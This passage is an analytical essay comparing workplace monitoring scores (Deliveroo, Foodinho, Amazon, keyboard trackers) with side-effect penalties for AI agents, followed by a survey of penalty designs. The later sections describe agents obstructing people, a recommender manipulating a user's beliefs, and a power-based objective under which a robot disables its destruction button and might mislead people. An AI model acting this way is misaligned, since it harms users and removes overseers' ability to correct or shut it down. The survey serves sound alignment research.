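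This version penalized sick riders less than Deliveroo's did. They could cancel without penalty until one minute before a slot, and the score used the last 28 days on which a rider had worked, so a week off sick didn't count as a week without orders. A rider who fell off her bike on the way to work would still get a no-show if she couldn't cancel or check in within ten minutes of the start.

Staying at home on weekend evenings lowered a rider's score more than missing bookings did. Suppose two riders in Florence have the same results on everything except high-demand slots. One works all six hours and gets a 5 for them, and the other looks after her children and gets a 0. This lowers her total by $0.17 \times 5 = 0.85$. Dropping from the best no-show result in the city to the worst would lower it by only $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$. A parent who keeps every booking can therefore lose more than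 three times as many points as a rider who misses more bookings than anyone else.

A court in Palermo ruled in November 2023 that the points system discriminated against disabled riders, older riders and those with special family circumstances because it rewarded the number of deliveries and availability at peak times (ANSA, 2023).

The 2024 decision also covers blocked accounts. The regulator opened its second investigation after the rider Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident during a delivery in October 2022, and news reports said the company had disconnected his account. Foodinho said an employee had disabled it manually so that nobody else could use it, and the system then sent Galassi the deactivation message by mistake. The menu of reasons for disabling an account didn't include death, so the employee chose "other".

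Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and recorded 53,861 blocked accounts, although only 36,545 couriers made a delivery that year. Many blocks had administrative causes, such as an expired document or too much cash not handed over, so the total doesn't show how many couriers were disciplined. The first notice of a block went out automatically, and a person became involved only when the courier sent in documents. The company said it never deactivated anyone for refusing work. Its software listed "many reassignments" and "bad rating" as possible reasons for a block, but Foodinho said it didn't use them in Italy and had asked Glovo to switch them off.

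The regulator fined Foodinho another €5 million. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the company had tracked riders' locations after working hours and had not told them in its block notices that they could contest the decision. The order also requires safeguards against discriminatory use of customer ratings, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

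### Cameras that watch drivers

In 2021 Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in its American delivery vans, most of which small contractors operate. The cameras film the road, both sides of the van and the driver. Software looks for events such as speeding, following too closely, running a stop sign, driving without a seat belt and looking away from the road. Some events set off a spoken warning and count toward the scores Amazon gives the driver and the contractor.

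In September 2021 Motherboard published interviews with drivers who said the cameras penalized them for things that were safe or beyond their control. When another car cut in front of a van, the camera could record the van as following too closely. Drivers also described getting distraction alerts for checking a side mirror. They could lose bonuses because of these alerts, and contractors said they lost money too.

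Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose a driver makes 180 stops in a shift and checks her mirrors four times at each. If the software misreads 0.5% of those 720 glances, she gets three or four false alerts a day. She can improve her score by checking her mirrors less often, but that makes her a worse driver. Nobody outside the companies knows the real error rate. Amazon said drivers could appeal and that people reviewed the appeals.

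Amazon also said that accidents fell by 48% in a pilot covering more than two million miles in 2020. Police in the United States record only about two crashes per million miles across all traffic, so the pilot may have involved few accidents, although Amazon presumably counted minor scrapes too. Without the number of accidents or a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

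Independent studies suggest that cameras can help, mainly when someone uses the recordings to coach drivers. In a 2010 study for the US truck safety regulator, two trucking companies recorded risky events and had managers discuss the videos with drivers. These events fell by 38% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no separate control group, and most of the events were things like hard braking, not crashes.

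A later study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, published in 2017, did have a control group. Researchers fitted monitors to 315 vehicles from two companies. With warning lights alone, risky driving didn't fall significantly more than in the control group. When supervisors also watched the videos with drivers and coached them, the odds of risky driving fell to about half that in the control group. This benefit doesn't require automatic deductions from bonuses, and a supervisor who watches the video can also see that the driver was checking her mirror.

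### Time away from the keyboard

Office software often measures work by typing and mouse movement. In December 2024, the French regulator CNIL fined a small real estate company €40,000 for using such software. The program recorded inactivity when an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct this time from her pay if she didn't justify it or make it up. The program also took regular screenshots.

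The company wanted to measure working hours and productivity. CNIL found that the software couldn't measure working hours reliably, because employees in meetings or on the phone are working without touching their computers. With a five-minute limit, the software records a 40-minute call to a client as at least 35 minutes of inactivity, so the employee who spends the most time talking to clients has the most inactivity to explain.

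Call centers have used similar rules for people working from home. In March 2021 the Guardian published training material from Teleperformance, a company that runs call centers around the world. According to the material, the system would show workers as idle if it detected no typing or clicking, and would report this to their supervisor. To fetch a glass of water, they were to select a break mode and give the reason. The software could also use webcams to look for breaches of the rules. Teleperformance said it wouldn't use the automatic webcam scans in Britain.

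Care work is harder to measure this way, since much of it is talking to people. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, had marked social workers as idle while they counseled patients in drug treatment, according to a former supervisor. Low keyboard activity could reduce their pay. At a hospice in Minnesota, chaplains earned points for each task. A visit to a dying patient could earn one point, attending a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter. Chaplains who needed points therefore had a reason to shorten visits and see more patients. These accounts come from staff, and neither case led to a ruling like the one in Bologna.

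Monitoring software sometimes correctly flags a worker who wasn't working. In 2023 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of an accountant whose employer had installed a time-tracking program on her laptop. Her timesheets listed about 50 hours more than the program could account for. She said she had been working from printed documents, which the program didn't track. The company's records showed that she had printed too little for that, and that she would have had to enter the results on the computer anyway. The tribunal ordered her to repay the wages. Her employer won because it had other evidence and she had a chance to answer, whereas an automatic deduction would have treated her the same as an accountant who really did work on paper.

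Workers also learn to produce the activity the software counts. Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in 2024 over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. Devices that move a mouse automatically are cheap and easy to find, so a high activity score isn't strong evidence of work either.

### How common these systems are and what they do

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey, published in 2025 and described in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), found that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These tools include ordinary scheduling software, so the figures are much higher than the share of firms that score workers for pauses or glances.

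Most managers said the tools improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern, such as unclear responsibility for a wrong decision, logic they couldn't follow, or too little protection for workers' health. The survey covered managers who use the tools, and the workers whom the tools measure may see them differently.

The European Commission's research center instead surveyed workers, more than 70,000 of them across the EU. In its results, also published in 2025, about 37% said their employer digitally monitored their working hours, and 24% said software automatically allocated their working time. Neither figure is limited to the stricter kinds of monitoring; clocking in, for example, is much milder than a webcam.

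The best summary of the effects of electronic monitoring is still a 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. Monitoring had practically no correlation with performance ($r = -0.01$) and a small positive one with stress ($r = 0.11$), so it accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people ($0.11^2 \approx 0.01$). These figures are averages over very different systems and can hide a large effect on the people with the strictest rules. Still, the performance result counts against the usual business case that monitored people get more done.

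A 2025 US Government Accountability Office review of more than a hundred studies found that monitoring workers has both benefits and harms. Monitoring can warn workers of danger or help show that they did their job properly, but it can also make them anxious or push them to work at an unsafe speed.

In the United States, a score can affect pay without anyone deciding that it should. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how scheduling and monitoring tools pass data to payroll software, which applies thresholds, automatic deductions and rules about who qualifies for a bonus. The paycheck doesn't show why the amount changed. The memo recommends that regulators be able to inspect the data, the rule, the resulting change in pay and who approved it.

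### What the EU Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It covers companies that organize people's work through an app or website, and most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or affect decisions about them, what data these systems use and how they reach their results. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, her private conversations, or anything from when she is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not use personal data to predict whether she will join a union or take part in collective action. At least every two years, they must evaluate how their systems affect working conditions and equal treatment.

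A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and if the decision infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation. The directive also forbids automated systems that put undue pressure on employees or endanger their health.

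Under these rules, a Deliveroo rider could have asked why she had dropped to the 5 p.m. group and could have had a person review her explanation. But the directive doesn't forbid ranking riders by weekend availability, so challenging that would still depend on discrimination law. The directive also doesn't cover an ordinary office that uses keyboard software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for other workplaces.

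Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken labor laws they already have (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU are still waiting for the directive's protections, although privacy and discrimination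 law already gave the Italian riders some of these protections.

### Bills in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have required employers to disclose workplace surveillance and limited what they could do with the data. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

California came closer in 2025, when its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have required a person to review the evidence before an employer disciplined or dismissed someone based mainly on an automated system's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools.

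The laws that did pass are narrower. Since 2022, private employers in New York State who monitor employees' email, calls or internet use have had to tell new employees in writing, but they don't have to justify the monitoring. Seattle goes further for app workers with an ordinance in force since January 2025. Platforms must normally give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, have a person review the case and share the records behind the decision. Couriers in Seattle can therefore see and dispute the evidence against them, which the social workers and van drivers have no general right to do.

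## How far the comparison between agents and workplaces holds

A warehouse score that counts a toilet break as time off task resembles a side-effect penalty that counts an eaten slice of cake as damage. Both can count an ordinary human act as a deviation, whatever its cause, and both can reward someone for suppressing it. But most workplaces don't demonstrate what the formal work predicts, which is that an agent will obstruct other people even though its designers never wanted it to. In those workplaces, the worker restrains herself, as her employer wants.

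### Earlier comparisons

Researchers who compare AI agents with workplaces often put the AI in the employee's position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts. No contract can cover every situation. In their example, two parties agree on delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday but don't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider similar gaps in reward functions routine and largely unavoidable. *Law Informs Code* (2022) likewise applies a classic 1975 management article on badly chosen employee rewards to AI agents.

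Deliveroo's score had this kind of gap because it made no allowance for a rider with a fever. But workplaces can confirm the predictions about interference only if the rider corresponds to the diner whose sushi the agent takes away, not to the agent.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, come closer to this version. They study people whom an optimizing system harms from outside, such as the residents of a town that a navigation app fills with traffic, and they include Uber drivers on low wages. In their model, a company chooses settings that do well on its own profit and on its picture of what is good for everyone else. If it chooses $\theta^*$, and would have chosen $\theta^\circ$ with a correct picture, the harm is

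$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ),$$

where $B$ is the true benefit to other people. If the chosen settings are worth 6 to them and the better ones 10, $\Delta B$ is $-4$. Economists call such a harm to others a *negative externality*. Amodei and colleagues used the same term for what a side-effect penalty should really prevent, and *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) recommends it for the unintended effects of optimization in general. A side-effect penalty can be seen as a designer's guess about $B$, and interference as one result of guessing wrong.

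However, Kulynych and colleagues are not concerned with side-effect penalties. The row-by-row comparison below combines the two literatures and is not an established finding in either.

### The two systems side by side

| | Agent with a side-effect penalty | Workplace score |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Changes in the world, or in what the agent could still do | A worker's scans, pauses, absences, glances or typing |
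| Baseline | The starting state, or a prediction of the world without the agent's actions | A fixed limit, the worker's own earlier output or her colleagues' results |
| Whether the cause of a deviation matters | Not with a starting-state baseline; an inaction baseline cancels what people would have done anyway | Not to the indicator, though a manager may ask afterward |
| Who sets the exchange rate between task and penalty | The designer, through the weight $\beta$ or $\lambda$ | The employer, through thresholds, warnings and pay |
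| Who acts to reduce the cost | The agent, by acting on people and things | Usually the worker, by changing what she does |
| What the affected person can contest | Nothing, in the experiments | Whatever the employer's rules and the law allow |

The baselines differ more than they seem to. An inaction baseline is a prediction of what would happen by default, while a workplace limit reflects what the employer wants, so it is closer to an engineer's set point. Employers do allow for some normal behavior. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), written for managers at the JFK8 warehouse in New York, subtracted 17 minutes from a worker's time off task for each 15-minute paid break. But the calculation did not estimate what the worker would have done without the scanner. Designers can stop some of an agent's interference by switching from a starting-state baseline to an inaction baseline,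 but a workplace score has no obvious equivalent of that fix.

The exchange rates also have different purposes. Turner and colleagues interpret the weight $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. A designer who doubts the reward chooses a high weight so that the agent does less damage if the reward is wrong. An employer sets a stricter limit on pauses because it wants fewer of them, not because it doubts its targets.

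The diner in the sushi test has no way to contest a penalty, while workers often do, though it may be narrow. At JFK8, regular employees with at least 90 days of service could appeal certain disciplinary decisions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but temporary agency staff couldn't. Gig workers may find it even harder to contest a penalty. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of app-based work in India, lists decisions that take effect automatically, a system in place of a human contact, and low transparency among the usual features of algorithmic management.

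People without a formal channel sometimes change the data that a system receives. Kulynych and colleagues cite Uber drivers who turned off their apps together to create an apparent shortage and raise prices. They also calculated which streets the town of Leonia, New Jersey, could slow down to keep a navigation app from sending drivers through. In their model, the app would normally route drivers through the town once highway traffic fell below about 31 miles an hour. If the town could make its streets up to 75% slower to drive, that threshold would drop to about 19. An agent with a side-effect penalty might treat such resistance as another change to prevent.

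### Charging an act without asking its cause

The best argument for the comparison is that, in both systems, the same number can have innocent or blameworthy causes. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* reports that time off task included bathroom breaks, conversations with colleagues and navigational errors.

Under the JFK8 guidelines, managers were to find out the cause, but only after the software had added up the minutes. Managers set the tool to count every gap of at least five minutes, and it showed who had the highest total. On each shift, a manager was to speak to the "top offender" and find out whether any "true barriers" justified deducting minutes. If the software had recorded her work wrongly, for example, the manager could move on to the person with the next highest total. Because the tool ranked people, a team could have a top offender even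 on a day when everyone had worked steadily.

A worker could therefore have her minutes removed, but she had to account for them first. Deliveroo riders likewise had to account for an accident before staff corrected their statistics. An agent that computes its penalty at every step has no stage for such explanations and corrections unless a designer adds one. The formal systems are harsher than the workplaces in this respect, so the comparison understates the problem.

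Evidence that the penalty changes behavior is weaker for workplaces than for agents. In the sushi test, the researchers could change the baseline and see the interference disappear. For riders and warehouse workers, the evidence consists of rules, testimony and surveys. These show that the incentive exists and that some people say they felt it, but not how many pauses a particular indicator prevented.

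### Workers are rarely the principals

A principal can instruct or correct the system. In the two Amazon cases, the employer is the principal, and the worker is someone the system measures. At JFK8, managers chose the tool's settings, and a worker could only explain her total. Amazon's French subsidiary could announce changes to its indicators, but its workers had no power to change them.

This objection doesn't defeat the comparison with interference, because the diner isn't the sushi agent's principal either. If an agent gains by keeping a dish on the belt, it gains just as much whether the person about to eat the dish is a stranger or the agent's owner.

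But the objection rules out workplaces as evidence about correction and shutdown. Those predictions concern an agent that hides from its principal or disables its off switch. When Amazon decided to change its indicators, its software didn't prevent the change. A worker can't change her score because her employer hasn't given her that power, and the same would be true if the score were kept on paper.

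One person can also be a principal for some decisions and not for others. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to book a trip, and her employer has the same assistant report how long she is away from her keyboard. She can cancel the trip but not the report. A rule that the assistant must never obstruct its principals would protect her decisions about the trip but not about her breaks, so a designer who relies on such a rule has to specify who is the principal for each decision.

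### Scores that serve output

A side-effect penalty is meant to restrain an agent's pursuit of its task, whereas a productivity score is part of that pursuit. Under the formal definition, an incentive counts as an interference incentive only if it remains when the task reward is zero. An employer that no longer cared about output would have little reason to count pauses, so most of the pressure on warehouse workers isn't interference under this definition.

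For this reason, workplaces do not confirm the predictions about side-effect penalties. They are better evidence for the broader problem that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, in which a measure goes wrong in situations its author did not think of.

Some workplace indicators resemble side-effect penalties more closely because they penalize the deviation itself, not only lost output. Suppose a packer stops for 35 minutes because of a migraine, then works faster and finishes the shift with as many items as her colleagues. Under the JFK8 guidelines, she could still have received a first written warning. The thresholds were in minutes, not items, and 35 minutes was enough unless her manager deducted some of them.

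The employer presumably penalized idle minutes because it expected less idle time to mean more items. The designer of a side-effect penalty doesn't expect it to improve the agent's performance on the task, and accepts some loss of performance.

### Pressure that managers intend

An agent that stops the pallet on its way to a person has done something its designers were trying to prevent. At JFK8, by contrast, the effect on workers was intended. The guidelines' stated goal was to make sure that workers "know that we are auditing" and keep their own time within the standard, not to write everyone up. According to Motherboard's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers*, Amazon had said that fewer than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or for missing required rates. That figure excludes warnings, and it could be low even under strong pressure,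 because few workers are dismissed if most obey the rule.

In France, CNIL concluded that the scanners put workers under "continuous pressure". CNIL and the Council of State disagreed about whether the monitoring was excessive, not about whether the employer had intended that pressure.

Bloomberg Government's *The Department of Labor Is Right to Dump Algorithmic Management* (2026), an opinion article, argues that "algorithmic management" is just a new name for old and normal business practices. If so, evidence about it is mainly evidence about how employers treat employees. Wu (2026), in *The New Architecture of Control*, describes how software now lets a company run a large, scattered workforce with little direct human supervision. An employer can therefore apply pressure to more people at lower cost, but the pressure is still intended.

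The objection therefore rules out the central workplace examples, in which people work faster and pause less because the employer meant them to. It leaves the effects no employer would want, such as a driver checking her mirrors less often to avoid distraction alerts, or an office worker buying a device to move her mouse. These effects are more like the failures in the formal work because the measure defeats a purpose of the person who chose it.

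Intent also affects what happens once someone discovers the problem. A designer whose robot hides the cake will want to fix the penalty, and better formulas would help. An employer may gain from the effect that workers complain about, so the workers may need a law or a union to change it. Kulynych and colleagues argue that companies often lack a reason to repair such harms.

### Who pays and who acts

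In the formal examples, the agent is penalized for what a person does and then interferes with that person. A worker is usually penalized for her own actions, which puts her in the agent's position, as in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison. If she skips a break to protect her score, she isn't interfering with anyone else.

The difference affects how much suppression to expect. Suppose a pause is worth $v$ to a worker and costs her $k$ through her score. She skips it only if

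$$k > v.$$

With $k = 3$, the worker gives up a pause worth 2 but takes one worth 5. The agent gets in someone's way when $\beta c(q_0 - q_1) > e$, a condition with no term for what the act is worth to that person. In the earlier vase example, the robot locks the cupboard whether giving the vase away is worth 5 to its owner or 500. The owner's determination could matter indirectly, if it made her harder to stop. An agent can therefore suppress acts that a worker under a similar penalty would go ahead with. But the worker who takes her pause bears the penalty in pay or warnings, whereas the owner of a penalized robot loses nothing if it lets her act.

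For this reason, a worker's restraint is poor evidence about what a penalized agent would do to other people. The comparison works much better where one person pays for another's behavior. Amazon's delivery contractors said they lost money because of the camera alerts their drivers received. If each alert costs a contractor $10 and a stern message reduces a driver's alerts from eight a week to three, the message saves the contractor $50 a week. The saving is the same whether the five avoided alerts were for texting or for looking in a mirror, and whatever the driver's reasons were. But the evidence comes from interviews and doesn't show how contractors treated their drivers as a result.

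An employer could reproduce the arrangement with software by giving an AI agent a supervisor's job and subtracting its team's idle minutes from its reward. As in the formal case, the agent would be penalized for what other people do and could act to prevent it, for example by assigning work without gaps or making breaks awkward to request. The purpose would still differ if the employer counted idle minutes to raise output rather than to limit side effects.

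### Human variation as a hazard and as a resource

Agents and workplaces can both treat a person's departure from the expected pattern as a fault. Engineers were debating this attitude long before anyone wrote a side-effect penalty. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial control rooms where a designer may regard the operator as "unreliable and inefficient" and try to remove her. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble, and the operator who remains has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Written procedures can't cover every event, so the plant depends on her to fill the gaps.

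An activity counter would record some of this work as idle time. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Experienced operators also brought a process to a new level more smoothly and with fewer actions than beginners, so a score based on the number of actions would rank the beginners higher.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can compensate for a failure and so hide it until it is too late to fix. The office controller that cools the room whenever someone turns up the heating could do this. If people keep turning up the heating because a window no longer closes, the cooling keeps the temperature record steady and hides the broken window.

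Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) developed a similar observation into a general contrast in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. Under Safety-I, investigators look for the causes of failures and remove them, and they treat people mainly as a hazard because people are the most variable part of the system. Under Safety-II, investigators study why things usually go right, which Hollnagel and colleagues attribute to people adjusting their work to conditions that nobody planned for. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, an investigator who studies only the failure learns nothing about the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the belief that work can be fully specified in advance to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which used time-and-motion studies to find the best way to do each task. They point out that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically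 in force, and that staff who tried to apply them all continuously would bring the system to a halt.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on Bainbridge and calls this variability an indispensable asset. Other safety researchers disagree. *Safety III* (2026) presents Safety-II as the opposite of the systems engineering approach to safety, and cites radiation therapy as a part of health care where modern safety engineering already works. *Variability threat or curse* warns that confidence in people's ability to cope can weaken prevention efforts. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say the same variability produces both good and bad outcomes, and well-engineered settings such as manufacturing need few adjustments.

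Suppose that five in 100 hospital cases need a departure from the procedure, and staff depart from it in those five and mistakenly in three others. Forcing them to follow the procedure would prevent three mistakes and cause five failures. In a factory where only one case in 100 needs a departure, and staff depart in that case and mistakenly in three others, the same rule would prevent three mistakes and cause one failure. A warehouse may be more like the factory, and a hospice or a delivery route in city traffic more like the hospital. A manager can't tell which situation she is in from the total number of departures, which is eight in the hospital and four in the factory.

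The people around an AI agent also depart from the plan in ways the system needs. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct it. The woman who interrupts her robot because it is using the wrong paint is part of that process. Her interruption is an unplanned change to the robot's surroundings, but without it the robot would keep painting the wall the wrong color.

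## Penalty designs that protect people's choices

The owner wouldn't have had to interrupt her painting robot if it had first asked her which color she wanted. A designer can build an agent to ask such questions, infer people's wishes from their surroundings, count their losses as its own, or earn reward when they have more options. These designs add people's interests to formulas that otherwise leave them out, but several can still give the agent a reason to get in someone's way.

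### Asking which changes are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the agent's surroundings as a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean. The agent doesn't know which features it may change, so it asks a person and treats each feature as off limits until it has permission. It chooses the question that minimizes its worst-case *regret*, the reward it might give up unnecessarily. Lindner and colleagues describe this method as choosing the most informative questions.

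Suppose a mopping robot has three ways to reach the sink and can ask one question before choosing. Crossing the carpet earns a reward of 10, moving a chair earns 8, and taking a long route that changes nothing earns 5.

| Question | Worst case after "yes" | Worst case after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | Gets 10, regret 0 | Gets 5 when moving the chair was allowed, regret 3 |
| May I move the chair? | Gets 8 when crossing the carpet was allowed, regret 2 | Gets 5 when crossing the carpet was allowed, regret 5 |

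The robot asks about the carpet, because its regret can then be at most 3.

The designer still has to list the features, so the robot won't ask about a socket left off the list. If the owner says no to changing the cake, a rule that covers only the robot's own actions still lets her eat it, but a rule that the cake must stay whole gives the robot a reason to guard it from her. The robot also can't rely on her answer about a chair that belongs to a housemate.

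Designers can require language-model agents to ask for permission before certain types of action. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label every software tool by its effect. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user's confirmation. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients can't unread it. Further training raised a small model's success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never used. However, the model's habit of asking for confirmation only partly carried over to the new tools. A model that hadn't seen the labels learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of particular tools.

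Larger models also act when they should ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models that were told to ask for clarification if a request was ambiguous. For example, one user asked for an email to be forwarded when two matched the description. In 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks, the models changed something before asking. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood more or less alone and 76.1% when it belonged to a thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets. Even the most careful model acted too early in 20% of cases.

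A user may not notice such a mistake, because the finished task can reassure them that nothing went wrong. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term *harmful success* for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended damage along the way.

### Inferring wishes from what people left behind

An agent can ask fewer questions if it learns from how people have already arranged their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) presents an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, which models what people might have done before the agent arrived and favors the preferences that best explain the present state.

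In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is pristine, so people have probably avoided it on purpose. If $\theta$ stands for a possible set of preferences and $s_0$ for the state the robot finds, then

$$P(\theta \mid s_0) \propto P(s_0 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Suppose the robot at first thinks there is a 50% chance that people mind footprints. The carpet would be this clean with probability 0.9 if they mind and 0.05 if they don't. After seeing the carpet, the robot should be about 95% sure that they mind ($0.9/0.95$).

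The method worked in small proof-of-concept environments, both for avoiding side effects and for learning tasks that people would want the robot to do. It gives little information about whether people care about things they had no reason to touch, because a vase in an unused corner would be intact either way.

Inferring people's preferences from the state of the world can also lead a robot to interfere with them again. Suppose the robot finds a whole cake on the counter and concludes that its owner likes whole cakes. If its reward depends on the cake staying whole, it has the same reason to stop her from cutting it as an agent with a starting-state baseline. To avoid this, the robot would need to infer why she made the cake, or at least revise its conclusion when she picks up a knife to cut it.

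*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of this problem, called *reward lock-in*. An agent that judges everything by a person's initial preferences may keep her from changing them. In the paper's example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories to satisfy those preferences.

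Using Bob's current preferences creates the opposite incentive. If he isn't a conspiracy theorist yet, he rates the first conspiracy post at $-100$. Once the posts have changed him, he rates each one at $+100$. Over three or more steps, the system earns more reward by changing him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

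### Counting other people's losses

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make other people's prospects part of the agent's reward. When their agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its final reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and $V(s')$ is the reward others could expect from state $s'$ onward. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over possible value functions $V$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, called *caring coefficients*, set how much the agent cares about itself and about others.

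In one experiment, two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. Each loses 1 point per step, and the second agent follows a fixed routine. In this version both work at the same time, so the first agent receives a share of the second one's reward as it is earned. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results depend on $\alpha_2$:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
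|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second ends up 90 points better off, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. If the first agent also goes second, it loses another 8 points and the second gains 8, so that is worthwhile only if $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1. A very small weight on the second agent's interests therefore prevented most of the harm.

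A larger weight can make the agent interfere with a third party. In another test, one agent has a garden and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the garden's owner, the considerate agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a single trespass now counts as a loss of 200. The fence forces a third agent to take a longer route.

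The designer must also choose carefully when to measure people's prospects. One version of the formula penalizes the agent if others' expected future reward falls below its starting value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed it for people who act after the agent has finished. If a designer used it while people were still acting alongside the agent, eating a cake would count as a loss. Suppose a woman will get 5 units of pleasure from her cake. Once she has eaten it, that pleasure is no longer in her future, so her expected future reward has fallen by 5. The version for agents that act at the same time as people avoids this mistake because it credits the agent with her pleasure as she eats.

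The experiments used grid worlds in which the other agents didn't learn. The researchers acknowledge that they have no method for obtaining realistic value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also found that an agent might avoid finishing its task if finishing would make it responsible for others' poor prospects.

### Rewarding people's power

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to measure the agent's own options, as AUP does. It proves that an agent that will learn its true goal only later should, until then, balance its expected reward against its ability to pursue whatever goal people may reveal. But the proof assumes that the agent can't influence when people reveal the goal. The paper also warns that an agent seeking to maximize its own power might prevent people from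 correcting it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reward the agent for *people's* power instead. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, $C_g$ is roughly the probability that she could attain it, discounted for delay. Her power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}.$$

The square gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. Suppose she can keep her cake, eat it or give it away, each without fail or delay. Her power over the cake is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the robot locks the cake in a cupboard, it can only stay whole, and her power falls to $\log_2 1 = 0$. The robot would therefore lose reward by locking the cake up, even if it doesn't know which of the three she wants.

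However, she also uses up her options when she eats the cake, so the robot has a reason to delay her. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. They argue that it would eventually obey, because a goal she could never get it to carry out wouldn't count toward her power. In their example, she makes a mistake 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. The number of times she must give the order is then about

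$$\frac{\ln(1-0.99)}{\ln 0.1} = 2.$$

The robot acts after one order and one confirmation. If people are more likely to make mistakes, it may ask more often, up to a point.

The objective has a worse effect on shutdown. In a simplified model, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing it permanently would leave them with less power. Heitzig and Potham also say the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them achieve their goals. They haven't tested the objective in experiments, and they call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

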